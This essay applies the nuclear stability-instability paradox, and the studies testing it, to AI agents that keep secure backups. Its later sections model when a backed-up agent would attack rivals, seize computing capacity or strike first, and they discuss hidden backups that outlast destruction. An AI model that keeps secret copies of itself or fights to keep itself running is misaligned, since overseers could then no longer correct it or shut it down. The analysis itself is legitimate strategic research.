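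The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is an imperfect example of secure nuclear forces making a state bolder. In March 1979 the Soviet leadership turned down Afghan requests for troops, partly because an invasion would damage détente and arms control. It changed its mind in December, when it feared that the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, might turn to the United States. Secure nuclear forces may have made the decision easier, but they don't explain the change, since they had been just as secure in March.

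The later period also looks less violent than the earlier one. The two wars that killed the most Americans during the Cold War, Korea and Vietnam, both began before 1967. The Vietnam War, which the United States entered in force in 1965, grew out of the end of French rule and was under way long before the superpowers reached parity. The United States also helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and backed a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

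Vietnam illustrates how nuclear risk can affect a war that neither side considers vital. Schram suggests that using tactical nuclear weapons there would have raised the danger of a full nuclear exchange, and that the United States might then have needed even more conventional forces before it was willing to keep fighting. On this account, American leaders kept the war non-nuclear partly because they would not have fought a more dangerous one. This supports the idea that believing escalation has a ceiling makes limited wars possible, but it doesn't show that the belief grew stronger, or the wars more frequent, once the Soviet Union had a secure second strike.

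The theory of the nuclear revolution predicted that competition would fade once both sides could retaliate, and the 1970s are good evidence against it. But for Snyder's argument to hold, small conflicts must *increase*, and a list of Soviet interventions after 1967 cannot show that they did when there is a comparable list from before 1967.

### Having weapons and having secure ones

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty men. A larger battle followed two weeks later, and in August the two sides clashed again, with more deaths, on the Xinjiang border far to the west. Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. The two governments opened border talks in October.

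China had tested a bomb in 1964, so both countries had nuclear weapons by the time of the clash. Bailo and Goldsmith observe that conflict between them was low from 1949 to 1964, when only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and rose substantially once both did. By this measure the clash supports the paradox, although the tension faded after about two decades. Kroenig and Trager, however, date China's ability to deliver a nuclear weapon to the Soviet Union to 1975. If stability requires that both sides be able to retaliate, the clash is evidence against the paradox, because it happened while the balance was still unstable.

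Neither conclusion is very firm. Kroenig and Trager measure missile and bomber range from capital to capital, and China could probably have hit Soviet cities in the Far East before it could hit Moscow. The alliance between the two countries is also an obvious alternative to nuclear weapons as an explanation for the low level of conflict in the 1950s, and that alliance had broken down by the time China tested a nuclear weapon.

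The two comparisons differ because acquiring nuclear weapons gives a state the power to destroy cities, while later hiding them in submarines adds no destructive power but prevents an enemy from disarming it. Snyder's claim concerns the second change. So does the question about AI agents, because a hidden backup would prevent an enemy from destroying the agent for good but would not increase the harm the agent can do. Even an undisputed finding that nuclear-armed states fight more small conflicts than other states would therefore be weak evidence about agents with backups.

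### What the statistical studies compare

Researchers have mostly studied when states acquired nuclear weapons, since that is much easier to record than when those weapons became safe. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found support for the paradox. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used what they considered more appropriate methods and found none. The newest large test, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026), examines indirect conflict, such as proxy wars. Kroenig and Trager are unusual in comparing nuclear dyads (pairs of nuclear-armed states) with one another. The table sets these studies beside Bailo and Goldsmith's. A pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year.

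| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result for lower-level conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | All pairs of states, about 455,600 pair-years | Both have nuclear weapons, or not | More risk-taking in less intense disputes |
| Bell and Miller | All pairs of states | Both have nuclear weapons, or not | No significant difference |
| Atwell and Logan | A large sample of pairs | Both have nuclear weapons, or not | Significantly more indirect conflict |
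| Bailo and Goldsmith | Three rivalries, 1954–2010 | After the second state got the bomb, against an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | More conflict in one of the three |
| Kroenig and Trager | Nuclear dyads only, 624 pair-years, 1950–1992 | Both can deliver weapons to the other's homeland, or not | A dispute in 10 per cent of pair-years, against 4 per cent |

### Nuclear dyads against all other pairs

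The first half of the paradox, that nuclear weapons prevent major war, is hard to establish with these data. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports that Rauchhaus's dataset contains no wars in 805 pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, and 62 wars in about 454,800 other pair-years. At the rate of the other pairs, one would expect only about 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years, so zero would be the most likely count even if nuclear weapons had no effect. The zero is strong evidence only if rivals like the United States and the Soviet Union would otherwise have been much more warlike than the average pair. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from history rather than the dataset.

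A standard regression also breaks down when one group contains no wars, because the best fit implies that nuclear weapons make war infinitely unlikely. Bell and Miller report that earlier work had estimated that nuclear dyads (pairs of nuclear-armed states) were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013), they attributed an overestimate of this kind to a computational error. Their own analysis found that nuclear dyads were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

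The usual correction can also mislead. Beiser-McGrath shows that in a simple comparison like this one, it amounts to adding half a case to each group. Half a war in 806 dyad-years is a higher rate than 62.5 wars in about 454,800, so nuclear dyads appear four or five times more warlike than other dyads, even though they fought no wars. Counting the Kargil war, which by some estimates passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, would make the rate for nuclear dyads about nine times that of the others, even without the correction.

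Disputes short of war are more common than wars, so the scarcity of cases is a less severe problem for the second half of the paradox. But most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, which makes average levels of conflict hard to compare. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, pairs of nuclear states average 0.25, pairs with one nuclear state 0.04, and pairs with none 0.01. The 25-fold difference between the first and last groups can't be read as the effect of nuclear weapons, because the non-nuclear average includes pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which would be peaceful with or without the bomb. Researchers can't learn much about India and Pakistan from such pairs. The pairs of nuclear states are also a mixed group, since 25 of the 44 had no conflict.

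A government with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to build nuclear weapons, so pairs of nuclear states would tend to have more disputes than other pairs even if the weapons changed nothing. Bell and Miller partly account for this by controlling for earlier conflict, and they no longer find the difference that Rauchhaus found at low levels of conflict. Their result seems more trustworthy to me, but finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a modest effect that the data are too thin to reveal.

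Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons. Suh (2023), in *Does the bomb really embolden?*, reanalysed this result and found that it relied heavily on including every pair of states and treating them as alike. Using methods that allow for differences between pairs, Suh found that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the targets of military disputes. The shift from an apparent emboldening effect to a deterrent one came mainly from changing which pairs the analysis compared.

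### Proxy wars that dispute counts miss

Most of these studies count militarized disputes between the two rival states. Such counts leave out Soviet arms used by Cuban troops in Angola and American missiles supplied to Afghan guerrillas. If secure rivals shift their competition to other countries, the number of direct disputes between them could stay flat or even fall while the paradox is operating.

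Atwell and Logan think this explains why earlier results were so mixed. They added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and found significantly more of it between states that both had nuclear weapons. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent* (2026), a podcast with both researchers, describes indirect conflict as including proxy war, aid to another country's security forces, covert action and cyber operations.

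This is the best recent evidence for the paradox, and it matches what the superpowers did. But it compares states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and the countries that can afford a nuclear arsenal are often those that can afford to arm rebels on another continent. The United States and the Soviet Union were both doing so before the Soviet Union had a secure ability to retaliate. To separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of being a superpower, we would want to know whether indirect conflict within a single rivalry rose as the rivals' weapons became harder to destroy.

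### Nuclear dyads against one another

Kroenig and Trager come closest to making that comparison. They studied the 624 pair-years between 1950 and 1992 in which both states had nuclear weapons, and called a pair stable if each state could deliver its nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a dispute in 32 of 306 pair-years, and unstable pairs in 14 of 318. If stability made no difference and pair-years were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

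The pair-years are not independent, though, because American-Soviet relations in 1961 depended heavily on those in 1960. The data involve nine nuclear-armed states, which can form at most 36 pairs, and the 46 disputes come from fewer than that. Kroenig and Trager adjust for this dependence in their main analysis, but such adjustments are less reliable with so few pairs.

Their headline figure is that moving from instability to stability is associated with a 952 per cent increase in the chance of a dispute. This figure controls for distance, trade, democracy and the balance of conventional power, and applies to a dyad that is average in all these respects, whose estimated yearly chance of a dispute rises from 0.05 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the direction of the finding is much better supported than its size. The 95 per cent intervals run from almost zero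 to 0.4 per cent for the first estimate and from almost zero to 3.4 per cent for the second. The percentage increase also depends on the dyad. In the type of model they use, the same estimated effect would raise a 4 per cent chance to about 24 per cent, a sixfold rather than a tenfold increase.

A more serious problem is that "stable" here means only that both sides can deliver a weapon, even if one side's force would be easy to destroy. The Soviet Union could reach the United States from 1956, so the Berlin and Cuban crises are counted as stable and support the paradox. Yet American officials in those years believed that they were far ahead, and it was doubtful that the Soviet Union could retaliate after a first strike. If stability were dated from 1967 instead, both crises would be counted as unstable and would be evidence against the paradox.

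Kroenig and Trager also try a stricter measure, on which a dyad is unstable if one side has at least 75 per cent of the warheads. This dates the change in the superpower balance to around the end of the 1960s, which is more realistic. The estimated effect remains statistically significant, but the coefficient falls from 1.05 to 0.54. The stricter measure also makes the United States and Britain an unstable dyad, even though they were allies, because the United States always had far more than three quarters of their combined warheads. Their peaceful relations lower the rate of conflict among unstable dyads for reasons unconnected with first strikes.

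Dispute-prone rivals might also build more secure forces because they expect trouble, in which case conflict would cause stability rather than the reverse. Kroenig and Trager test this in two ways. First, they estimate how likely each pair of states was to become stable, given its members' power, and adjust for that. The estimated increase in disputes is then about 400 per cent. Second, they exclude the main nuclear rivals (the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan). The effect remains significant, and they conclude that their main findings hold, but the coefficient falls to 0.32, less than a third of its original size. They report 624 pair-years for this test too, which cannot be right if those rivals were excluded.

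Higgins et al., in *Survivability not superiority*, found that states with an assured second strike were consistently more likely to win nuclear crises, but found insufficient evidence that a larger arsenal helped. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises. They studied who wins a crisis after it begins, but a government that expects to win also has more reason to start one.

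### Three rivalries and their synthetic doubles

Bailo and Goldsmith think that writers on the paradox have relied too much on the superpowers and on India and Pakistan, which attracted attention because they seemed to fit the theory. These cases give the theory little support because scholars built it to explain them.

Bailo and Goldsmith use a method called synthetic control to estimate how much conflict a rivalry would have had if the second state had never acquired nuclear weapons. Since no other pair of states is enough like India and Pakistan to serve as a comparison, they use a weighted mixture of several pairs, chosen to match the level of conflict between India and Pakistan up to 1990, when they say Pakistan acquired its arsenal. The best mixture was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and almost all the rest Nicaragua and Costa Rica. If the real rivalry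 becomes more violent than this synthetic one after 1990, nuclear weapons may be the reason.

Conflict between India and Pakistan jumped after 1990, while the synthetic control, which estimates the level of conflict without nuclear weapons, hardly changed. The paradox predicts this result, but the revolt in Indian Kashmir had broken out in December 1989, just before the treatment date, and synthetic control cannot separate its effect from that of the bomb. The scale also treats all wars with at least 1,000 deaths on a side as equally deadly, and the analysis averages each year with the four before it. As a result, the years around Kargil score higher than those around the war of 1971, which killed many more people.

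Bailo and Goldsmith date India's bomb to 1988, the year Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, visited Beijing and largely settled a border confrontation. Conflict between China and India stayed close to zero afterwards, as it did in the synthetic version. The data stop in 2010, a decade before Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in the Galwan Valley. Conflict between the United States and North Korea after 2006 was lower than in the synthetic version, but the data cover only four years, and North Korea did not convincingly show until 2013 that it could put a warhead on a missile.

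Bailo and Goldsmith had too little data from before the bomb to build synthetic versions of the superpower rivalry or of China's rivalry with the United States. They note that conflict in both rivalries rose soon after the United States acquired nuclear weapons in 1945, did not clearly jump again when the other side acquired them, and eventually declined a good deal. Only one of the three cases supports the paradox, and a rebellion could also explain that one, so the support is weak. The results are also weak evidence against Snyder's own version, because none of the three tests accounts for when either side's weapons became secure.

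### Why a war at sea may be easier to start

The United States and China can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, as the superpowers could by the 1970s. Still, Hiim and Tunsjø judge that the risk of a limited war in East Asian waters is higher than the risk of a land war in Europe was during the Cold War, and that such a war might become a limited nuclear war. If they are right, the effects of secure retaliation vary by place, and a single average across all nuclear dyads would hide that variation.

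Tunsjø had already given geographical reasons for this view. A Soviet attack in Europe would have sent an army towards NATO's capitals, and nobody could have been sure where it would stop. In East Asia the main disputes are at sea. Tunsjø argues in *Another Long Peace?* that water makes a full invasion less likely, so America's maritime allies worry less about their survival. Leaders might then risk a war over a maritime dispute, or strike first against an opponent's navy, because they expect the fighting to stay limited. The Diplomat (2019) also argues that water barriers probably prevent a major war but raise the risk of a limited one.

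The second reason is the balance of conventional forces. NATO's heavy reliance on nuclear weapons in the early Cold War made its nuclear threats easier to believe. Tunsjø writes that the United States does not have to fight the Chinese army on the mainland to preserve the balance of power in East Asia. The United States also still had stronger conventional forces than China when he made the argument. A country's threat to use nuclear weapons is less convincing if it expects to win without them. China's navy and missile forces have grown a great deal since then, which weakens this reason more than the first.

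Tunsjø also expects the location of conflict to differ from the Cold War, when the superpowers avoided fighting in Europe and backed opposite sides in Africa and Asia. The United States and China are more occupied with each other in the western Pacific, so they should take part in fewer proxy wars elsewhere. Events could refute this prediction, but the two countries have not fought, so for now it rests on reasoning alone. The reasoning is also less persuasive for Taiwan than for a disputed reef, because a war over Taiwan could end its existence as a self-governing society, and a government facing that has little reason to limit its resistance.

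In Hiim and Tunsjø's comparison, both sides' ability to retaliate is roughly what it was in the later Cold War. According to Tunsjø, the difference is how much a country could lose in a small war. A country can lose a fleet without the enemy's army getting any closer to its capital, so its leaders may be more willing to risk the fleet.

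## What a secure backup changes in the argument

At worst, a small war could lead to a nuclear state losing its cities. An AI agent with a secure backup could lose its computers, money and allies in an all-out war and still be restored afterwards. Snyder did not have to account for a rival that could recover in this way.

Research on AI and war mostly concerns conflicts other than those between AI agents with backups. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies political scientists' theories of war to people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines when an AGI would turn on human authority and does not cover conflict among several AGIs. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni,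 2022) discusses conflict between AGIs, but focuses on when technical research could reduce it. None of these works is about Snyder's paradox, so applying his premises to agents with backups relies mostly on reasoning, with no cases to check it against.

### Protecting the weapons or protecting the agent

A missile submarine protects a country's weapons but not its people. *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, a chapter first published in 1960 (Schelling, 1980), explains why strategists wanted this. Measures against surprise attack aim at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people", and the weapons most worth protecting are the ones that kill the most people, because they can punish an attacker but can't disarm anyone. Schelling compared the result to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which rulers who did not trust each other handed over family members as security for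 a promise. Nuclear missiles let each government hold the other's population hostage without moving anyone.

A secure backup protects the agent itself, which an enemy would otherwise threaten to destroy, but leaves the agent's means of hurting others exposed. This is nearly the reverse of a secure second-strike arsenal, which protects a state's weapons but not its population. The nearest equivalent among states would be a country that could put its entire population beyond the reach of any bomb while its missiles stood in the open.

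Snyder's first condition was that neither side has a full first-strike capability. A backup alone doesn't satisfy this condition. It would prevent an attacker from ending the rival's existence, but the attacker could still stop the rival from hitting back unless the rival's means of retaliation also survived.

Schelling illustrated the danger with the revolver of the Old West, which allowed either man to kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Each had a reason to shoot first, which would disappear if both were certain to live long enough to shoot back with "unimpaired aim". A backup instead guarantees that a man who is shot will return to life a month later, possibly unarmed. Whoever shoots first still wins the fight, but the loser no longer loses everything, so each man has less reason to fire at a sudden movement that may mean nothing. In this respect, backups should make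 war by false alarm less likely, even between agents that can't retaliate.

Backups also deter attempts to destroy an agent, because the agent can be restored afterward. This is deterrence by denial, which NATO sought from its conventional forces, whereas nuclear missile submarines deter by punishment. It works only against an enemy that wants to eliminate the agent, because one that wants the agent's computers can still seize them.

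Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack from deterring extreme provocations by threatening a strategic response, and from making smaller aggression unprofitable through limited countermeasures. According to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that uses these categories, an America with a first-rate deterrent against direct attack and very little else would be most unlikely to go to war if the Soviet Union gradually squeezed Berlin. An agent with a perfect backup and nothing else would be in much the same position if a rival took its customers one by one.

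### The Cold War dispute over civil defence

Nuclear strategists argued about what would happen if one side could protect its people. Payne (2021), in *Redefining “Stability” for the New Post-Cold War Era*, describes a doctrine under which missile defences and fallout shelters counted as destabilising, because they might let a country escape punishment. American arms control officials told Congress that the Soviet Union would improve stability by deploying nuclear forces that the United States could not counter. On this reasoning, secure backups on both sides would be disastrous, because they would protect nearly everyone each side could threaten, all at once.

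The doctrine had many opponents. Payne thinks it was too narrow even for the Cold War and points out that declared American policy began to move away from it in the mid-1970s. In 1977 President Carter ordered a review of what both superpowers' civil defence programmes meant for strategy. The *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* shows that the officials who carried it out could not agree. Some thought a government able to protect its people would be readier to act, which would make its threats more believable. They worried that a Soviet lead in civil defence would encourage Soviet risk-taking and undercut American confidence in a crisis. Others thought civil defence made no difference, because the destruction would be enormous either way. A third group considered it dangerous because it might give leaders the illusion that they could limit the damage.

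*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records a similar split. Some observers believed that civil defence strengthened deterrence, and others feared that it would lead people to see nuclear war as "survivable" instead of "unthinkable". Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, thought that Soviet leaders already considered it survivable. *The Nitze Scenario* quotes his 1976 description of the Soviet Union's "meticulously planned civil defense", which he took as a sign that the country was prepared to fight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Carter's directive required the American programme to "enhance deterrence and stability", which the older doctrine had said civil defence could not do.

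The fear that shelters would give leaders a false sense of safety does not apply to a backup that works. A leader who overrated shelters could in principle learn the facts and become more careful. But an agent that takes more risks because it really would survive is not mistaken, so better information would not restrain it. The fear of Soviet risk-taking applies more easily, because it concerned protection that was partly real. The underlying point is that a threat deters less when the punishment would do less damage. Wohlstetter made this point in 1958, when he noted that quite modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten bombs on cities within tolerable limits.

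The review estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the Soviet population would have survived the immediate effects of a massive nuclear exchange in the mid-1980s if the cities had been evacuated, compared with 60 to 80 per cent if people had stayed where they were. But the exchange would have damaged 70 to 90 per cent of the industrial targets in each country, whatever anyone did to protect them. Some analysts thought that a large surviving population might even slow the recovery by using up stockpiles and overwhelming what was left of the medical system. An agent that lost its computers but kept its backup would face a milder version of this problem, because it wouldn't need food while it waited for replacements.

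Evacuation also needed about a week's warning, and nobody knew whether a country could sustain it for more than a month. A rival would have seen the cities emptying and inferred that the country was preparing to take a risk. An agent's backup is always in place, so the agent gives no such sign before it takes a risk.

This analogy draws on a dispute that nobody settled. Neither superpower ever had good enough protection to show whether it would have made leaders bolder, and the officials who thought civil defence was irrelevant assumed that it had not influenced decisions in past crises.

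### When a small attack pays

A simple calculation shows how protection might change an agent's decision. Suppose an agent is considering a limited attack on a rival, perhaps to seize some rented computing capacity. The attack succeeds with probability p, the prize is worth v, and the attempt costs c. With probability e, the conflict escalates to all-out war. The agent then suffers losses D that no backup can restore, such as its computers and allies, and it also risks permanent destruction. X is the value it places on surviving, and s is the chance that it can be restored. The attack pays if

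pv − c > e(D + (1 − s)X)

For simplicity, the agent's loss from an all-out war is the same whether or not it had already won the prize. The figures in the table are invented. In every row p is 0.6, v is 10, c is 2 and X is 200, so the attack is worth 4 before the agent considers escalation.

| Situation | Chance of restoration (s) | Losses a backup can't restore (D) | Chance of escalation (e) | Expected gain from attacking |
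|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 20 | 5% | −7 |
| The challenger has a backup | 95% | 20 | 5% | +2.5 |
| Both have backups, and the defender escalates more often | 95% | 20 | 20% | −2 |
| Both have backups and can retaliate heavily | 95% | 200 | 1% | +1.9 |

Without a backup, the agent does not attack its rival, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 220 outweighs the gain even from an attack that is certain to succeed.

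Once it has a backup, the agent attacks. The prize, the odds and the chance of all-out war are the same as before, but the agent now loses an average of 30 instead of 220 if all-out war breaks out. It would attack even with a 36 per cent chance of success. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure, which makes it likely that two sides will disagree about who would win. An agent without a backup could badly overestimate its chances and still not attack, but the same error could lead an agent with a backup to attack.

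A secure backup encourages small wars, as in the stability-instability paradox, but for a different reason. Snyder's challenger starts a small war because a large one is unlikely, whereas the backed-up agent starts one because it could tolerate a large one, which is no less likely than before. Snyder's paradox also includes stability at the level of all-out war, which is missing here. Each attack has a 5 per cent chance of leading to all-out war, and there are now attacks where there were none, so the risk of all-out war rises.

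The same reasoning applies to the agent's own survival. With s at 95 per cent, each attack carries a 0.25 per cent chance of destroying the agent for good, which rises to about 22 per cent over a hundred such attacks. An agent without a backup would have made none of these attacks. A backup could therefore make permanent destruction more likely if it leads the agent to take dangerous actions often.

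How the agent estimates s also matters. In this example, the attack is worthwhile only if restoration has a better than 70 per cent chance of working. An agent that believes the figure is 95 per cent, when it is really 50, expects to gain 2.5 when it should expect to lose 2. Here the old fear of an illusion does apply. Extra copies also help less than one might think. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* points out that the usual calculations fail if the risks to the copies are linked or if a large collection of backups becomes a tempting target. Suppose an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of finding each of three copies. If the three searches are independent, at least one copy survives 97 per cent of the time. Add a 10 per cent chance that a single discovery, such as a list of storage sites, exposes all of them, and the figure falls to about 88 per cent. Adding more copies to the same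 list could not raise it above 90 per cent.

If the defender also has a backup, it expects to survive an all-out war and so has less reason to give way. At the table's assumed escalation rate of 20 per cent, the attacker loses 2 on average and is better off not attacking. This is close to Snyder's opposite hypothesis, in which fear of escalation also deters lower-level conflict. Two agents with backups might leave each other alone because neither can rely on fear of all-out war to make the other give way.

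The last row is Snyder's own case, in which both agents can retaliate heavily. Each would now lose about 210 in an all-out war, so both try hard to avoid one, and the chance of escalation drops to 1 per cent. That makes the small attack safe enough to be worth 1.9. The backup is only part of the reason, since without one the agent would still break even. The result depends mostly on how far the fear of retaliation lowers the chance of escalation. If the chance fell only to 2 per cent, an agent that attacked would lose on average. Jervis's doubts about whether anyone can keep a small war small apply here just as they do to states.

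In 1960, before Snyder's essay, Schelling wrote that all kinds of limited war "might become less inhibited" once all-out surprise attack was no longer possible. But he added that limited retaliation would become more believable for the same reason, since a government could strike back moderately without expecting an all-out attack in return. A limited reprisal adds to the attacker's losses. If it raises c from 2 to 5 in the last row of the calculation, the attack goes from a net gain of 1.9 to a net loss of 1.1.

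### Backups on one side or both

The 20 per cent in the table was an assumption, and the risk a defender would accept may be different. Suppose the defender also values the prize at 10, would lose as much as the challenger in an all-out war, and would be certain to keep the prize if it raised the risk of such a war. It should then be willing to raise the risk until the expected damage reaches 10. The challenger will attack only if the risk is too low to cancel its expected gain of 4. The next table uses the earlier figures without heavy retaliation.

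| Who has a backup | Highest risk the challenger would accept | Highest risk the defender would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Both | 13% | 33% |
| Only the challenger | 13% | 4.5% |
| Only the defender | 1.8% | 33% |

When both sides have backups, each will accept about seven times as much risk as when neither does. The defender is still more determined than the attacker by the same ratio, so it should still prevail in a contest of nerve like the one Powell describes. But it now has to threaten a risk of over 13 per cent to deter an attack that a 2 per cent risk would have deterred before. If either side misjudges the other and the crisis runs its course, all-out war is far more likely.

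The outcome is different if nobody controls the risk. In Schram's model, escalation comes from accidents, which don't become more frequent when the defender stops being afraid. A steady 5 per cent accident risk would deter the challenger if neither side had a backup, but not if both did. So backups on both sides lead to more small attacks if the danger is mostly accidental. They might not if the defender can raise the danger at will and make its rival believe it, though Schram doubts that it can.

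The case where only one side has a backup is simpler and more worrying. If only the challenger has one, the defender will accept a risk of at most 4.5 per cent, which isn't enough to deter a challenger willing to accept 13, so the challenger can keep taking things. If only the defender has one, it will accept more risk than the challenger, so the challenger leaves it alone. Either way the protected agent does better, much as some of Carter's officials feared a better-sheltered Soviet Union would. The review listed "equivalent survivability" as a possible aim of American policy, meaning that roughly the same share of each country's people, leaders and economy should survive a war.

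The protected agent might also go beyond small attacks and launch a full first strike, because its backup would let it survive retaliation with tolerable losses while its rival would be permanently destroyed. The rival can foresee this and has no backup, so it has a strong reason to strike early if it thinks an attack is coming. Secure second-strike forces are supposed to remove that pressure. Strategic stability is probably worst when only one side has a backup.

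For the same reason, the period before an agent finishes its first backup could be dangerous. Goldstein describes how a state that expects to lose ground may fight a preventive war while it still has a chance, and cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Both sides might prefer a bargain, but the rising side can't easily promise not to use its advantage later. An agent about to become impossible to destroy is a rising power in this sense. A rival that learns of the planned backup in time may prefer to attack before it is finished.

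A potential attacker might not learn of the backup in time, because copying a file is much harder for others to observe than building a submarine. Snyder assumed that both sides know neither can disarm the other. A hidden backup that nobody believes in will protect the agent after an attack, but it won't discourage anyone from attacking. Whether an agent could prove that it has a backup without revealing its location is a question about inspection and trust between AI systems.

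### Beliefs about the ceiling

Snyder's challenger also needs to believe that the defender will keep the conflict small. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate but each is safer not cooperating if it doubts the other. In the paper's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

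A backup could make this harder. If it raised the payoff from mutual total war from 0.1 to 0.2 and changed nothing else, each side would need to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. But a backup would presumably also help an agent that held back and was attacked anyway. If that payoff also rose, from 0 to 0.1, the required confidence would return to 50 per cent. The effect of backups on restraint in this game therefore depends on which payoffs they raise. They weaken restraint when they raise the payoff from mutual total war without also raising the payoff for an agent that is attacked while holding back. This might happen if an agent had time to prepare its restoration only when it expected total war.

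Goldstein follows Schelling in arguing that wars stay limited at conspicuous stopping places, such as a coastline, a national border or the first use of a nuclear weapon, which give each side some confidence that the other will stop. Each side expects the other to notice the line because everybody notices it. Schelling thought that these limits depended largely on tradition. Small nuclear weapons had become technically similar to artillery, he wrote, but they were still different because people had come to expect that nobody would use them.

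Goldstein doubts that such lines would limit a war between AI and humanity, because they usually apply to both sides, and the two sides would have too little in common. A belligerent spares the enemy's civilians partly to protect its own, and there may be "no AI civilians, and no AI hostages". Two AI agents wouldn't have this problem, since each has servers, accounts and stored copies and could retaliate in kind. But they have no past wars from which to learn what the other regards as a limit. It's also hard to see why they would stop at ten disabled servers rather than eleven. The step from attacking a rival's running systems to hunting for its backups would be conspicuous enough to serve as a limit, but no precedent yet establishes it as one.

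Goldstein notes that data centres may be inside cities, so attacking an AI system could kill large numbers of people. Two agents might therefore find it difficult to fight only each other. If their conflict cut off a city's power, the government would probably not care which agent had started it, and its response could shut down both. This gives agents a reason to keep their conflicts small even if they don't fear each other.

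### Dissatisfied agents, strong and weak

Snyder's argument needs at least one dissatisfied side, and a backup doesn't give an agent anything to fight over. There is still reason to expect that some agents will be dissatisfied. Goldstein repeats the common argument that more power and resources make almost any goal easier to pursue. That argument is about AI and people, but it would also apply to two agents that need the same scarce computers. An agent that already has the means to finish a modest task would be unlikely to enter a conflict, whether or not it had a backup.

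The dissatisfied side must also be able to win something below the ceiling. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) make an argument close to Snyder's about a state that has AGI while its rivals have only nuclear weapons. They suggest that if those weapons still deter direct attack, the state might pick proxy fights "with impunity" without greatly raising the risk of all-out nuclear war. The state's advantage comes entirely from its greater strength at the lower level, and the nuclear balance only keeps its rivals from responding drastically. Between AI agents, too, the one that is stronger below the ceiling should gain most if the ceiling holds.

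Kapur's account of Pakistan leads to a different prediction for a weak challenger. On that account, a weak state can attack a strong one because the strong one fears that a full response would end in nuclear war. A backup for the strong side removes that fear, and so removes the weak side's protection. Suppose a weak agent steals something worth 10 from a strong one. The strong agent could recover it by attacking with everything it has, at a 10 per cent risk of all-out war. Without a backup, the strong agent would expect to lose 22 by attacking, so it puts up with the theft. With a backup, it would expect to lose only 3, so it attacks.

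If Kapur's theory is right, backups should lead to fewer small attacks by weak agents on strong ones. Under Snyder's reasoning about strong challengers, there could still be more attacks in the other direction. The theories are easier to tell apart with AI agents than in South Asia, where India's recent strikes fit both.

The weak agent's own backup gives it one advantage that Pakistan lacked. Pakistan's generals had to consider that India might defeat their country outright, but the weak agent may come back each time a strong one defeats it. If the weak agent also owns little, the strong agent can take little from it, and it could become a permanent nuisance. Threats wouldn't achieve much, so the strong agent's best remedy would be to keep the weak agent away from the computers and accounts it needs.

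### What a backup leaves exposed

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes hurting an opponent from overpowering it. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose". A driver can make another driver give way by threatening a collision, but Schelling notes that the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". If an agent with a secure backup had nothing to lose, its rivals could not deter it by threatening punishment and would have to rely on defending themselves.

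Most agents would have something to lose, however. The losses grouped as D in the calculation could be small or very large, depending on the kind of agent.

The most obvious thing an agent needs to restore itself from a backup is a computer to run on. If an enemy has seized or destroyed every large data centre within reach, an agent that needs one might wait years for enough capacity to run at full strength, while an agent that can run on a single ordinary machine would hardly be affected.

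An agent may also have spent a long time building up contracts, access to other people's systems, and the trust of its partners. A backup preserves the agent's record of these but doesn't keep them in place while the agent is gone. Other companies won't necessarily hold a contract open for an agent that has disappeared for six weeks, and a rival may have taken the business by then.

Lost time could matter more than either. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, and treats such shifts in power as a major cause of war. An agent that spends three months on a disk while its rival improves may return intact but permanently unable to compete. If progress is this fast, D could be so large that the agent is nearly as vulnerable as a state, even with a backup. A delay of a few days could also make restoration useless to an agent with a deadline, for example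 if its task was to win an auction on Friday and it is restored on Monday.

An enemy could also threaten whatever the agent's goals depend on, so one agent could be much harder to deter than another with an identical backup. Suppose an agent's purpose is to keep a particular hospital running. A backup on another continent protects the agent but not the hospital. An enemy that can destroy the hospital can threaten the agent as effectively as it could threaten a state by targeting a city, and threatening the agent's own survival as well would add almost nothing. By contrast, an agent that only wants to prove theorems could continue anywhere with a computer, so a backup protects nearly everything it cares about.

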